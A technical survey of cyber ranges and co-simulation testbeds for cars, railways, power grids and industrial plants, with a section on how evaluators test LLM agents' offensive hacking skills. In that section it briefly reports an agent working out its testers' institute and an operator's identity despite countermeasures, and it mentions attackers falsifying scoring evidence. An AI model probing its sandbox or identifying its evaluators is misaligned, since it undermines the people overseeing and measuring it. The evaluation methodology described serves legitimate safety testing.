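# Cyber-range and co-simulation testbeds for cyber-physical systems, and what they can show about AI agents' offensive cyber capabilities

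## Test environments for vehicle networks and for AI agents

Cyber ranges and co-simulation testbeds let people attack a copy of a system instead of the working one. Engineers use them to learn what a cyberattack could do to a car or an industrial plant. AI evaluators have begun to use similar environments to learn what language models can do as attackers. A test that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

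### Cars and plants as cyber-physical systems

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or a water plant, computers sense and control a physical process. NIST, the US standards agency, describes these systems in *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016) as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components" and lists traffic flow management, manufacturing and energy supply among their uses.

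A car's computers are called electronic control units, small controllers that each run a function such as the engine, the brakes or the airbags. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace them to the 1970s. By the 1980s cars had so many that running separate wires between them had become unwieldy. In 1986 Bosch released the Controller Area Network (CAN), a standard that lets many controllers communicate over one shared pair of wires. CAN is now in all vehicles and has spread to factories, aircraft and medical devices. A modern car typically has more than 100 controllers, according to Li, Khandelwal and Shanker (2025), in *FAV-NSS*.

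On a CAN network, every controller receives every message. If two controllers start to transmit at the same moment, the message with the higher priority goes through and the other waits. This design is cheap and robust, and it worked well when nothing outside the car could reach the network. It is less well suited to a connected car, because an attacker who takes over one controller can use it to read all the traffic, imitate other controllers, or block their messages with high-priority traffic.

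Cars also exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment such as traffic signals. *OpenCAMS* (2025), which presents a simulation platform for connected vehicles, describes these links as enlarging the attack surface and allowing jamming, false signals and injected messages. The term "vehicle network" covers both these radio links and the links inside the car.

The close industrial counterpart to vehicle networks is operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. Its main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other actuators.

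### Why not attack the real thing?

In July 2015 *Wired* described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, broke into a Jeep Cherokee over a wireless link from miles away and cut its transmission while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway outside St. Louis. The car stopped in the road, and a truck had to weave past. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, collected the reactions. Many readers thought it reckless to run the demonstration among people who had not agreed to take part, and Hackett pointed out that a deserted parking lot or a test track would have been safer. The security researcher Robert Graham replied that the risk was small and the benefit very large. Graham had a point about the benefit, since Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the story. But nobody could repeat that experiment the few hundred times needed to measure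 anything.

Live plants are worse places to test, because they can break before anyone attacks them. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three cases. In the first, a scan to identify the machines on a network activated a nine-foot robot arm, which swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. In the second, staff ran a similar scan to make an inventory, which hung the system controlling a chip-making process and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they went beyond it into the control system and locked it up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

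Duggan explains that this equipment stays in use many years longer than ordinary computers. Its processors are generations old and its networks are slow, so traffic that an office computer would handle easily can overwhelm it. Flaws from sloppy programming can also go unnoticed for years because normal operation never triggers them. Duggan advises testers to look for such flaws, but only on test equipment.

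That is still the official advice in the United States. NIST's current *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) suggests simulations or tabletop exercises to protect production systems. Most researchers seem to agree. *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing*, from Lancaster University, reports that most research on testing industrial systems either moves the target away from the live environment or develops specialised tools.

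A physical copy of the target is the obvious substitute, and for some purposes the best, but *NSB2* (2026), a paper on simulating networks, describes such copies as "expensive, brittle, and difficult to adapt". A laboratory that can buy one car can't easily buy a city's worth of cars and traffic signals. So most testbeds replace some parts of the target with software, and how useful the results are depends on which parts they replace.

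### One braking controller, tested several ways

Suppose an engineer wants to know how false messages on a car's internal network would affect its braking. The braking controller reads the pedal position and the wheel speeds, calculates how hard to brake, and sends a command to the brakes.

In a **simulation**, the engineer writes a model that computes how the controller would behave, without running its real software. The model might take in the pedal position and wheel speeds and output a brake pressure a few milliseconds later. It is inexpensive, and the engineer can run it thousands of times on different roads and at different speeds. However, the model contains only what its author thought to include. If the real software crashes on a malformed message, the simulated controller will keep braking. The model can just as easily fail where the real software works. For example, the real software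 may reject an implausible wheel speed that a simple model accepts, and the simulated car then fails to stop.

**Emulation** removes that source of error by running the controller's real software on substitute hardware. Flaws in how the software handles messages now show up, as do any safeguards the manufacturer built in. The hardware is still artificial, and so are the exact timing and electrical behaviour.

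A **hardware-in-the-loop** test puts the real braking controller on a bench. A computer simulates the moving car and sends the controller the wheel speeds it would receive on the road. The controller sends back brake commands, which change the simulated car's speed and therefore the next readings, closing the loop. Li and colleagues trace the method to flight simulation, fly-by-wire controls and missile guidance, fields in which a failed test of the whole vehicle is very costly; car makers adopted it later. Because the real controller runs in real time, the simulation has to keep up, which becomes harder as the engineer adds more physical detail.

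Researchers use these terms loosely. Li and colleagues call their system a hardware-in-the-loop framework, but its four controllers, including one for the engine and brakes, are processors configured on a reprogrammable chip and linked by a virtual CAN network. By the definitions above, that is closer to emulation. The system still lets researchers measure delays that they would have to assume in a purely mathematical model, and its designers needed those measurements to test intrusion detectors. *ConvoyNext* (2025), a paper on testing vehicles that drive cooperatively, divides the options differently, into pure simulation, software-in-the-loop (real control software in a simulated world), hardware-in-the-loop and real-world driving. Knowing which parts of a test are real is usually more informative than knowing what its builders call it.

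To study how one car's faulty braking affects the traffic behind it, an engineer would need separate simulators for traffic and radio, and perhaps a third for the physics of the car. **Co-simulation** means running several simulators together and passing data between them at agreed points in simulated time.

A **testbed** is any environment built for running repeatable experiments on a system without using the live one. The braking model becomes a testbed once the engineer adds a way to start it from a known state, introduce the attack, record what happens and repeat the run. Any of the set-ups above can serve as a testbed, alone or in combination.

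A **cyber range** is a testbed made of networked machines in which people or programs carry out attacks and defences. In a range, an attacker might have to start from an office computer at a repair company and go through a server that distributes software updates to reach the braking controller's network. The engineer in the earlier tests skipped these steps by placing the false messages directly on the network.

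Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds*, define the terms differently, with ranges reproducing office IT and testbeds reproducing operational technology. They also found that the two are converging, which is a good reason not to rely on that distinction. Most of the ranges in their review exist to train people or run exercises, and the first one publicly reported was the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range. They cite an earlier survey's finding that simulated ranges are easy to enlarge, while emulated ones are easier to validate.

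### When the attacker is a language model

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a model with software tools and a program that lets it use them in a loop. The evaluator states a goal, and the model chooses an action, such as a computer command. The program carries out the action and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or exhausts its budget. A run is one complete attempt, from a fresh start to one of these stopping conditions.

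The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluators build sandboxes from virtual machines, which are complete computers that run as software on a larger server. This lets them install software with known vulnerabilities without exposing anyone else to it. They also have to control what information reaches the agent, which is harder than controlling network traffic. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures.

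In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk given when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute's first automated tests used capture-the-flag challenges and that it adopted ranges later. In these puzzles, which security enthusiasts solve in competitions, the designer hides a string of characters, the flag, on a server with a security hole, and competitors score points by finding it. Grading takes one line of code because the answer either matches the flag or doesn't. This suited AISI, which often had only a short time with a model before its release. For public puzzles, competitors' solving times also provide a ready-made human baseline.

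They also come with published solutions, which a model may have seen in training. All-or-nothing scoring was another problem, because an agent that failed at the last step got the same score as one that never got started. Evaluators therefore added intermediate checkpoints and read logs of the agent's actions.

Ghanem's larger complaint was that the puzzles did not much resemble the systems AISI was worried about. They nearly always ran on Linux servers, whereas company networks also run Windows and plants may use specialised real-time systems. A puzzle usually consisted of a few machines that could all reach one another, so there was little to explore and there were almost no false trails. Much real intrusion is patient, tedious reconnaissance, and competitions are not designed around that. Finding a string also doesn't show whether the agent could cause a physical effect. The puzzles seldom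 included defensive monitoring, although Ghanem would probably have wanted to check first whether an agent could avoid detection.

Ghanem acknowledged that any one of these faults could be patched. AISI instead built ranges from scratch because existing ones were a poor fit. Some dated from an earlier generation of AI, and many of those for human trainees steered the player towards a single lesson. The new ranges had several operating systems, divided networks, monitoring and, in some cases, an emulated industrial controller to test whether the agent could affect it. The attacker started with a foothold in the network, so the ranges did not cover breaking in.

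*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also includes ranges alongside puzzles, because only ranges require an agent to chain its attacks across a network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is based on the observation that a model may do well at separate tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. This observation doesn't obviously support Irregular's conclusion that single-task tests underestimate the risk, since a model that passes every separate task but cannot combine them will look more dangerous in such tests than it is. Either way, scores on separate tasks are poor predictors of whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

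Cyber ranges are in short supply. Ghanem doubted that automatic generators could produce a coherent network, where, for example, a document on one machine reveals something useful about another. But *RangeFactory* (2026), which argues that experts had designed only a small, fixed collection of ranges, describes a generator that has assembled 1,148 of them from single-vulnerability environments. That number does not show how well the ranges represent a real company's network.

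The lack of defenders is the more serious gap. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) judge that the puzzles may be approaching saturation, when good models solve nearly all of them. They call for tests against people who can notice an attack and fight back. AISI's own ranges still lacked active defenders in spring 2026, more than a year after Ghanem's talk.

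### Three claims that a test may support

A successful attack on a testbed could be presented as evidence that the attack is possible, that it has a certain effect, or that the attacker has a certain capability. These claims need different evidence, and the Jeep example shows how much they differ.

Miller and Valasek showed that a remote attacker could disable the Jeep Cherokee's transmission. One success on the real vehicle is enough to show that an attack is possible. A success on a testbed shows this only if the weakness it exploited also exists in the real target, and was not introduced by the testbed's builders through a mistake or simplification. A failed attack proves much less, because another attacker might have found another way.

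The drive did not show how much harm such an attack does. Measuring the harm, for example as the extra metres a car takes to stop, requires a comparison with the same car on the same road without the attack. The result also depends on the experimenter's assumptions about speed, tyres, drivers and traffic, so it can be badly wrong even when the attack is real.

Miller and Valasek's attack also did not show who else could have carried it out. Miller was a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, and Valasek directed vehicle security research at a consultancy. A claim about an attacker's capability has to hold for systems the attacker has not yet encountered. It also has to state what access the attacker started with, which tools and hints it had, and how much time or computing it could use. AISI states such limits in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.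 After Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a company network, AISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access, but declined to say the same of well-defended ones.

Failure is hard to interpret here too. The same model got stuck in the office-IT part of AISI's industrial range and did not finish, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished the range.

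Engineers who test cars and industrial plants have had decades to learn how a testbed can mislead them, and they have developed checks against this. Evaluators of AI agents have had a few years, and the attacker they are testing may have read the solution beforehand or worked out who is testing it. Which checks make claims that an attack is possible or has a certain effect credible, and do they still work for claims about the attacker?

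## How co-simulation joins traffic, network and hardware

Suppose the car with the braking controller brakes hard in traffic and broadcasts a radio warning, which an attacker delays. Whether anyone crashes depends on where the other cars are, how quickly each can slow down, what their sensors detect and when the warning arrives. No single simulator computes all of this well, so engineers couple several. The coupling introduces timing errors, and in an experiment about delays these can be larger than the effect of the attack.

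### Why one simulator is not enough

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source traffic simulator that moves thousands of vehicles through a road network, using simple rules for how drivers follow the car ahead and change lanes. It can handle a whole city because it leaves out most of the detail in and around each car, with only crude vehicle physics and no three-dimensional scenery for simulated cameras to capture.

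CARLA, a driving simulator based on a game engine, has the opposite strengths. It computes a car's motion in detail, along with the images and distance readings that its cameras, radar and laser scanners would produce. But it lacks the standard models of traffic flow and does not simulate radio. OMNeT++, a network simulator, follows each message from sender to receiver and calculates whether it arrives late or not at all. It needs the positions of the senders and receivers to do this, but on its own it models the movement of cars only roughly.

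These programs also work on different time scales. Hoelger, Schrab and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing HLA Time Management Overhead via Preemptive Execution*, report that traffic simulations typically advance in steps of 100 milliseconds to a second, while a cellular network starts a new frame every millisecond. A single program running everything at the radio's pace would update every car a thousand times a second, when ten would be enough.

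### One cycle of a coupled run

*OpenCAMS*, the connected-vehicle platform, joins these three simulators. Before a run, the user gives them a common map. One tool converts CARLA's road map into a format SUMO can read, and another exports building outlines so that OMNeT++ can weaken radio signals that pass through them. The user also chooses which simulator controls each car, typically CARLA for the few that need full sensors and SUMO for the rest.

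In the developers' example, the simulators exchange data every 0.1 seconds of simulated time. One cycle goes as follows:

1. SUMO moves the traffic forward by 0.1 seconds.
2. OMNeT++ requests the new positions, moves its radio transmitters and receivers to match, and simulates the messages for that interval. It then signals that it is ready for the next step.
3. A small linking program fetches the same positions and updates the cars and traffic lights in CARLA, which does its sensor and driving calculations. The linking program then signals that it is ready too.
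4. Once SUMO has both signals, it advances the traffic again and the cycle repeats.

The developers describe how a collision warning would work in this loop. OMNeT++ carries a message from a braking car to a car in CARLA, whose software has to process it and brake in time. SUMO then simulates whether the sudden braking disrupts traffic further back. OMNeT++ and CARLA exchange data only through SUMO, so the traffic behind cannot respond to the braking until a later cycle.

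All this happens in simulated time, so if OMNeT++ needs longer to simulate a busy radio channel, SUMO and CARLA pause until it has finished. If CARLA is slow to compute laser-scanner data, SUMO and OMNeT++ wait for it. A simulated minute might take an hour, but no program gets ahead of the others, and the user can reproduce the run.

The earlier CARLA-SUMO-Artery platform is less strict. It keeps its traffic and network simulators in step but lets CARLA run asynchronously, which the OpenCAMS developers warn can misalign events. The load on the computer could then affect whether a warning arrives in time for the driver to brake.

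The OpenCAMS paper shows the three programs running together on one of CARLA's ready-made towns. It lists attacks that researchers could study with the platform, such as false identities, replayed messages and tampering with traffic signals, but reports no results from any of them and no comparison with real cars. The evidence so far shows that the coupling works, but not that the platform's predictions are right.

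### Fixed steps and events

OpenCAMS uses fixed-step coordination, in which the programs exchange data at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. This is simple and suits traffic, where cars move all the time, but it suits radio less well because messages can arrive between exchanges. With a 100-millisecond interval, a message that arrives 3 milliseconds after an exchange does not reach the other simulators for another 97 milliseconds.

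Event-driven coordination lets programs exchange data when an event occurs. Each program reports the time of its next event to a coordinator, which lets the program with the earliest one run first. Suppose the traffic simulator requests to advance to second 10, but the network simulator has a message due at second 4. The coordinator runs the network simulator to second 4 and delivers the message before handling the traffic simulator's request. The coordinator has to ensure that no program receives a message timestamped earlier than the time that program has already reached.

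Coordination is easier if a program can guarantee that it will send nothing for a while, a guarantee engineers call *lookahead*. A traffic simulator with one-second steps has a lookahead of one second, so the other programs can safely run that far ahead. A cellular network simulator has no lookahead, because a phone might transmit at any moment.

As a result, the simulators send many requests for permission to proceed. Hoelger and colleagues simulated 40 seconds of one car sending data over a cellular network. In the run with the lightest load, the traffic simulator generated 166 events and the network simulator generated 381,940. The run took 140 seconds of real time, much of it spent on requests and replies.

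Hoelger and colleagues noticed that most network events don't concern any other program, so they let the network simulator run ahead until it produced one that did. This cut the run time from 140 seconds to 74, a saving of 47%. With four times as many messages, the run time fell from 379 seconds to 274, a saving of 28%. Even the fastest run took nearly twice as long as the 40 seconds it simulated. That is no great problem in pure simulation, but it rules out connecting a real controller, which has to run in real time.

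### What the standards do

Without a standard, engineers have to write a new connection for each pair of simulators. Two standards reduce this work in different ways.

The High-Level Architecture (HLA), an IEEE standard, connects whole simulators, which may run on different computers. It is based on the premise that no single simulation can meet every need (IEEE, 2025). The simulators exchange data through a central program, the runtime infrastructure, which also controls when each may advance in simulated time. A fixed-step simulator requests a particular time, while an event-driven one requests the time of its next event. The runtime infrastructure can grant both kinds of request in the same run, so a traffic simulator and a radio simulator can each keep their own way of handling time.

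The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for packaging individual models. A model of a brake, for instance, becomes a ZIP file that lists its inputs and outputs and contains compiled code, source code or both. According to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, more than 230 tools support the format. If the package includes source code, engineers can run the same model on a desktop computer or on a hardware-in-the-loop platform.

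An FMI model made for co-simulation normally contains its own solver, the code that works out its equations over time. The program that imports the model controls when it advances and passes values between it and the other models. FMI does not specify how that program coordinates the models, so two programs could load identical models and get different results because one exchanges data less often.

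In the first two versions of FMI, models could exchange values only at fixed communication points (Modelica Association, 2021). Version 3.0, released in 2022, also allows exchanges between those points. A model can end its step early when an event occurs, and shared clocks let several models handle an event together. Version 3.0 also makes it easier to package a controller's software as a "virtual" controller, which brings the format closer to emulation.

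OpenCAMS uses SUMO's own control interface for its main loop instead of either standard. This works because it joins three specific programs. HLA is more useful to laboratories that expect to keep adding programs.

### Adding real hardware

Some attacks depend on details that a simulation leaves out. *Evaluating the Effects of Cyber-Attacks on Cyber Physical Systems* (Potteiger, Emfinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of flooding a controller with traffic and injecting code into it. The controller's processor, memory and operating system determine how badly a flood slows it. An engineer can measure the slowdown on the real controller but would have to guess it in a simulation. The real controller also runs its own firmware, the software built into the device, as it would in emulation.

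But a real controller's clock keeps running while OMNeT++ catches up. If the next wheel-speed reading is late, the controller will act on the old one or report a fault, so every simulator in the loop now has to finish its work on time.

Crues and Dexter (2025) of NASA, which connects simulators to flight hardware in this way, express the requirement as a time budget in *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts*:

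margin = step length − (computing time + overhead)

In one example, each time step lasts 25 milliseconds. The simulator takes about 9 milliseconds for its calculations and 3 for overhead, leaving a margin of 13. Every simulator's margin must stay above zero, because the slowest one limits the speed of the whole co-simulation.

Engineers can forbid overruns, or allow a late simulator to catch up over the following steps. Catching up may be acceptable when astronauts are practising a docking, but it is a poor choice for testing an attack that delays messages, because the controller cannot distinguish a reading the attacker delayed from one the simulator delayed.

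In *Bridging Worlds* (2018), Buse, Schettler and colleagues from Paderborn University and dSPACE, a German maker of test equipment, connected this kind of hardware to a traffic simulation that was not designed for real time. Their dSPACE hardware-in-the-loop system simulated one car in detail and updated it every millisecond. They linked it to SUMO, which computed traffic in steps of 100 milliseconds, and OMNeT++, which handled radio messages as events.

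The team solved this by having SUMO work one step ahead. Every 100 milliseconds, the dSPACE system sends the test car's position to a linking program, and this message serves as the clock signal for everything else. The linking program immediately sends back the positions of nearby cars, which SUMO computed during the previous cycle. It then sends the test car's new position to SUMO and starts the next step. SUMO has nearly 100 milliseconds to compute that step, and the hardware never has to wait for it.

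Between exchanges, the dSPACE system estimates the other cars' positions from their last known movements. The linking program passes on radio messages for the test car immediately, without waiting for the next exchange. The disadvantage of working ahead is that the surrounding drivers respond to the test car's position one cycle earlier.

The team tested the set-up with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front and could have behaved wrongly if traffic data arrived late. The linking program always replied within 4 milliseconds, and SUMO never took more than about 11 of the 100 milliseconds available to it.

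These margins are comfortable, but the test was easy. The road was a simple ring, and the team expected radio simulation to become the bottleneck in scenarios with more communication. The cruise control also seems to have run as a model on the dSPACE system rather than on a separate production controller. The experiment showed that the interface was fast enough for a small scene. The next step, connecting a real controller to a city's traffic, would be harder.

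### When 2.5 metres matters

The OpenCAMS example and the Paderborn system both exchange traffic data every 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 metres in that time. Shorter intervals reduce this distance but require the simulators to exchange data more often.

| Time between exchanges | Distance covered at 25 m/s | Exchanges per simulated minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 m | 60 |
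| 100 ms | 2.5 m | 600 |
| 10 ms | 25 cm | 6,000 |
| 1 ms | 2.5 cm | 60,000 |

A simulator that keeps a car at its last known position will place it up to 2.5 metres behind its true one. A simple improvement is to assume that the car has continued at the same speed, much as the dSPACE system does. If the car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after an exchange, the estimate will be wrong by ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04 metres by the next one, an error that would affect few experiments.

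Late reactions are harder to correct, because the following car cannot use an estimate to detect that the car ahead has just begun to brake. If the following car is moving at 25 metres per second and receives this information 100 milliseconds late, it travels another 2.5 metres before it starts to slow down.

Whether that matters depends on the size of the effect under study. If an attack delays a warning by two seconds, the following car travels 50 metres further before braking, and an error of a tenth of a second, or 2.5 metres, changes the result by 5%. The same error is negligible if an attack on traffic signals adds several minutes to a journey.

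Now suppose the attack delays the warning by only 50 milliseconds. The car should travel 1.25 metres further, but in a testbed where messages take effect only at the exchanges, it never does:

- A warning that would have arrived 20 milliseconds after an exchange now arrives 70 milliseconds after it. Either way it takes effect at the next exchange, so the attack appears to do nothing.
- A warning that would have arrived 70 milliseconds after an exchange now arrives 120 milliseconds after it and misses the next exchange. It takes effect a full 100 milliseconds later, and the attack appears to add 2.5 metres.

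If the car would otherwise have stopped with 2 metres to spare, the true effect of the attack is a near miss, but the testbed will report either no effect or a collision.

Averaging over many runs can help if the warnings are sent at different moments relative to the exchanges. About half the runs would then show no effect and half would show 2.5 metres, which averages to the correct 1.25 metres. But co-simulations are designed to be repeatable, so a hundred runs started in exactly the same way may all produce the same wrong result, and the experimenter could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

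A better check is to rerun the experiment with a shorter interval. If the measured effect changes noticeably, the original interval was too long. Delivering messages immediately, as the Paderborn system does for its test car, also removes this error, although the traffic around the car still responds in steps of 100 milliseconds.

### Two testbeds at Vanderbilt

Researchers at Vanderbilt University have measured effects so large that such small timing errors hardly matter, but their results raise other problems.

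Potteiger and colleagues at Vanderbilt and NIST built a railway testbed around Train Director, a simulator that moved the trains. The rest of the system consisted of 24 components, each running on its own small computer. They included ten signals, six track switches, the communications equipment and the operator who sent the commands. The computers were similar to those a real system might use, but they were not railway equipment and ran software written for the experiment. The testbed could therefore show how such processors and networks behave under attack, but it could not reveal flaws in a real signal's firmware.

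In the first experiment, an attacker delayed commands to two signals and one switch. Of the six trains, two arrived on time and four were late. Two of the late trains were delayed further because they were following another late train. This kind of knock-on effect is difficult to predict from the software alone.

In the second experiment, the attacker also disabled two other switches. Four of the six trains were again reported as late, but they could never arrive with the switches disabled, so "never arrived" is more accurate than "late". The researchers point out that the reported delays are limited only by the length of the run, which was 200 minutes. A longer run would have produced larger delays from the same attack, so the size of the delays means little.

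One train that was late in the first experiment was on time in the second, even though the second attack included the first. The researchers do not explain why. Perhaps the trains that delayed it in the first experiment were stuck elsewhere in the second.

The attack in the first experiment held back commands for many minutes, so any effect of the processors' own timing would be too small to see in the results, since it is probably a matter of milliseconds. A pure simulation would very likely have found much the same delays. The hardware would have mattered more in an experiment on how much network traffic a signal's processor can handle before it stops responding.

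*Integrated Simulation Testbed for Security and Resilience of CPS* (Neema, Potteiger and colleagues, 2018) describes a later testbed that joins road traffic, communications and hardware under HLA. The testbed can combine SUMO and OMNeT++ with simulators of railways and power grids, and run many variations of an experiment at once on cloud computers. One program communicates with the physical circuit boards, and another translates between the boards and the simulators. Researchers can also measure an attack on the boards and use the measurements in a larger simulation, so they do not have to buy a board for every junction in a city.

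The team used this testbed to study nine sets of traffic lights on a university campus with a major trauma hospital near its centre. Some of the lights were simulated and adjusted to queues reported by sensors in the road. The others ran on the circuit boards and followed a fixed timetable. The attacker falsified the sensor data for simulated lights and disabled lights on the boards.

The average trip took 284 seconds without an attack and 512 seconds with both attacks, an increase of 80%. Neema and colleagues give no separate figures for the two attacks, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the false data and how much from the disabled lights.

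Average speed fell much less, from 24.45 to 21.22 miles per hour, or 13%. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in trip time, because a trip of 284 seconds at the first speed covers about 1.9 miles, while one of 512 seconds at the second covers about 3.0. Drivers may have taken much longer routes to avoid the blocked junctions. Or a few cars may have been stuck for a very long time while most were hardly affected, which would raise the average trip time a lot but lower the average speed only a little. The averages fit either explanation, but the two would affect an ambulance trying to reach the hospital very differently.

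## Fidelity and the checks that establish it

The campus experiment at Vanderbilt supports the claim that disabling traffic lights slows cars down, which almost any reasonable traffic model would show. But it can't predict how long an ambulance would take to reach the hospital, because that also depends on which detours drivers choose and whether they make way for a siren.

**Fidelity** is how closely a testbed reproduces the target system in the respects that a given claim depends on. A testbed can have high fidelity for one claim and low fidelity for another, so calling it "high-fidelity" means little without naming the claim.

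### Faithful enough for what?

Fidelity is different from realistic graphics, though people easily confuse the two. Graphics matter in a test of a camera-based pedestrian detector, which may react to shadows or clothing, but an engineer could test the effect of false messages on a car's internal network without any graphics.

Detail can mislead in the same way. Adding tyre temperature to a braking model gives the engineer another number to estimate, and it improves the model only if the temperature figures are right and the claim being tested depends on them.

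A testbed is repeatable if the same experiment gives the same result each time, but that result may still be wrong, as in the example of the 50-millisecond delay.

Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from an experiment, not of the testbed. An experimenter who compares rush-hour traffic under attack with normal traffic at midnight will reach an invalid conclusion, even if the testbed reproduces both perfectly.

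A testbed might combine a crude traffic model, in which all cars keep the same gap and brake equally hard, with a radio simulator that times every message to the microsecond. This testbed looks well suited to testing a claim that a jamming attack makes one in ten collision warnings arrive more than 100 milliseconds late, because how hard a car brakes after a warning doesn't affect when the warning arrived.

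The same testbed is nearly useless for testing the claim that jamming causes five extra crashes per thousand warnings. Crashes depend on reaction times and braking, which the traffic model barely represents, and precise message timing does not make up for that. Many traffic simulators also use driving rules that prevent collisions under normal settings, so the crash count might stay at zero whatever the attacker did.

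The first claim is less safe than it looks, because radio delays depend on how many cars are transmitting near one another. If the crude model spaces cars evenly when real ones would queue at a junction, it will underestimate radio congestion and therefore the delays. This hardly matters on an empty rural road, but it might change the answer in a city. The wording of a claim does not always show what it depends on, so the experimenter may have to test for this, in this case by bunching the cars together and checking whether the delays grow.

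### Verification and validation

**Verification** means checking that a model meets its specification, and **validation** means checking that the model matches the world well enough for its intended use.

Suppose the specification for a braking model sets a car's deceleration at 8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 25 metres per second should then stop in 25² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 39 metres, and the program passes this verification test if it gives that distance. But if a real car on a wet road slows at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 62.5 metres, so the program is wrong for wet roads even though it implements its specification correctly.

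The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle rules used in many countries, also distinguishes verification from validation. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes validation as measuring a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". Verification includes looking for bugs and estimating numerical errors, such as those from exchanging data too rarely. Engineers can do much of the verification at a desk, but validation needs real-world measurements.

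### Six checks on an experiment

Even with a good model, an experimenter can run or score an experiment badly. Six checks guard against the main errors.

| Check | What the experimenter does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| No-attack baseline | Runs the same scenario without the attack | Blaming the attack for harm that would have happened anyway |
| Known-solution check | Reaches the goal with a reference solution hidden from the attacker | Mistaking an impossible task for a strong defence |
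| Verified reset | Restores the testbed between runs and confirms that nothing carries over | Counting the effects of an earlier run |
| Independent record | Collects the scoring evidence where the attacker can neither see nor change it | Trusting evidence that the attacker has falsified |
| Sensitivity test | Repeats the experiment with changed assumptions | Presenting an arbitrary choice as a finding |
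| Physical comparison | Repeats the experiment on real equipment | Trusting a model that is wrong about the target |

A study of a pedestrian-warning system shows why attack tests need a baseline run without the attack. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, searched for dangerous situations in which the system might fail to detect someone crossing the road. The system warns the driver but does not brake. In one simulator, the car hit the pedestrian in 396 of 400 scenarios, including all 171 in which the system had detected the pedestrian. Counting collisions in these scenarios would therefore show little about the effect of an attack on the detector, because nearly all of them end in a collision without one.

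The power-grid experiments at RWTH Aachen University in Germany illustrate several of the other checks. *Investigating the Cybersecurity of Smart Grids Based on Cyber-Physical Twin Approach* (Sen, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2022) describes a small physical copy of part of the grid in Terni, Italy, with the measured power flows scaled down to what the laboratory equipment could handle. The researchers first ran it normally, as a benchmark for their attack. *A Cyber-Physical Digital Twin Approach to Replicating Realistic Multi-Stage Cyberattacks* (Sen, Bleser and colleagues, 2023) describes the addition of a software version of a laboratory grid, where the researchers tried their attacks before moving to the physical equipment.

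Trying the attacks in software first served much the same purpose as a known-solution check, since it showed that the attacks could work. The researchers were also the attackers, so they didn't need to hide the solution from anyone. The check matters more with outside testers, because if they fail to open a simulated valve, a defence may have stopped them or the builders may have forgotten to connect the valve.

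Resetting a physical testbed requires restoring its equipment as well as restarting its computers. One of the 2023 attacks made a battery charge faster. After a restart, the software would be back in its original state, but the battery would still be fuller than before and could store less solar power in the next run. The experimenters would have to measure the battery's charge and return it to its original level.

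An attacker who falsifies commands may also falsify the control room's readings so that the grid looks normal. The 2022 laboratory had a nearly independent record from power meters at the inverters and the transformer, and from network taps that copied the traffic. However, the battery's control system used readings from the same meters, so a careful experimenter would score the attack from readings saved before they crossed the network under attack.

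UNECE recommends varying a model's parameters to find the ones that affect the results most. Engineers then know which ones to measure most carefully. The railway experiment at Vanderbilt would have benefited from a sensitivity test with runs twice as long, because the length of its runs limited the reported delays.

For the physical comparison, Sen and colleagues ran three scenarios in both the software grid and the laboratory: normal operation, a denial-of-service attack on a remote control unit, and falsified commands to the battery. The power curves followed the same patterns in both, clearly enough to tell the two attacks apart. But the software version missed short spikes because its power model calculates only steady states. It could therefore support a claim about how much extra power the site draws during an attack, but not about whether a surge would trip a protective switch.

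The team describes the match as highly accurate but gives no numerical measure of the difference. They also ran the control software on Raspberry Pis, which are small general-purpose computers, to avoid damaging real controllers, so the laboratory comparison tested the model of the electrical equipment but not how a commercial controller's firmware would respond.

### How much does emulation distort?

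CyberVAN is a testbed for military radio networks, in development since 2008 with US Army funding. Real applications run in virtual machines and send messages through a simulated radio network. A virtual machine's clock, like a real controller's, normally keeps running when the network simulator falls behind, so messages would seem to arrive late. CyberVAN avoids this by slowing the virtual machines' clocks to the simulator's pace.

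CyberVAN's developers measured how much error this machinery introduced, using a scenario in which a platoon of 24 people searched the area around a volcanic crater in Hawaii for 20 minutes. Each person carried an emulated tablet running the civilian version of an app that US forces use to share their positions, and the tablet sent its location every three seconds.

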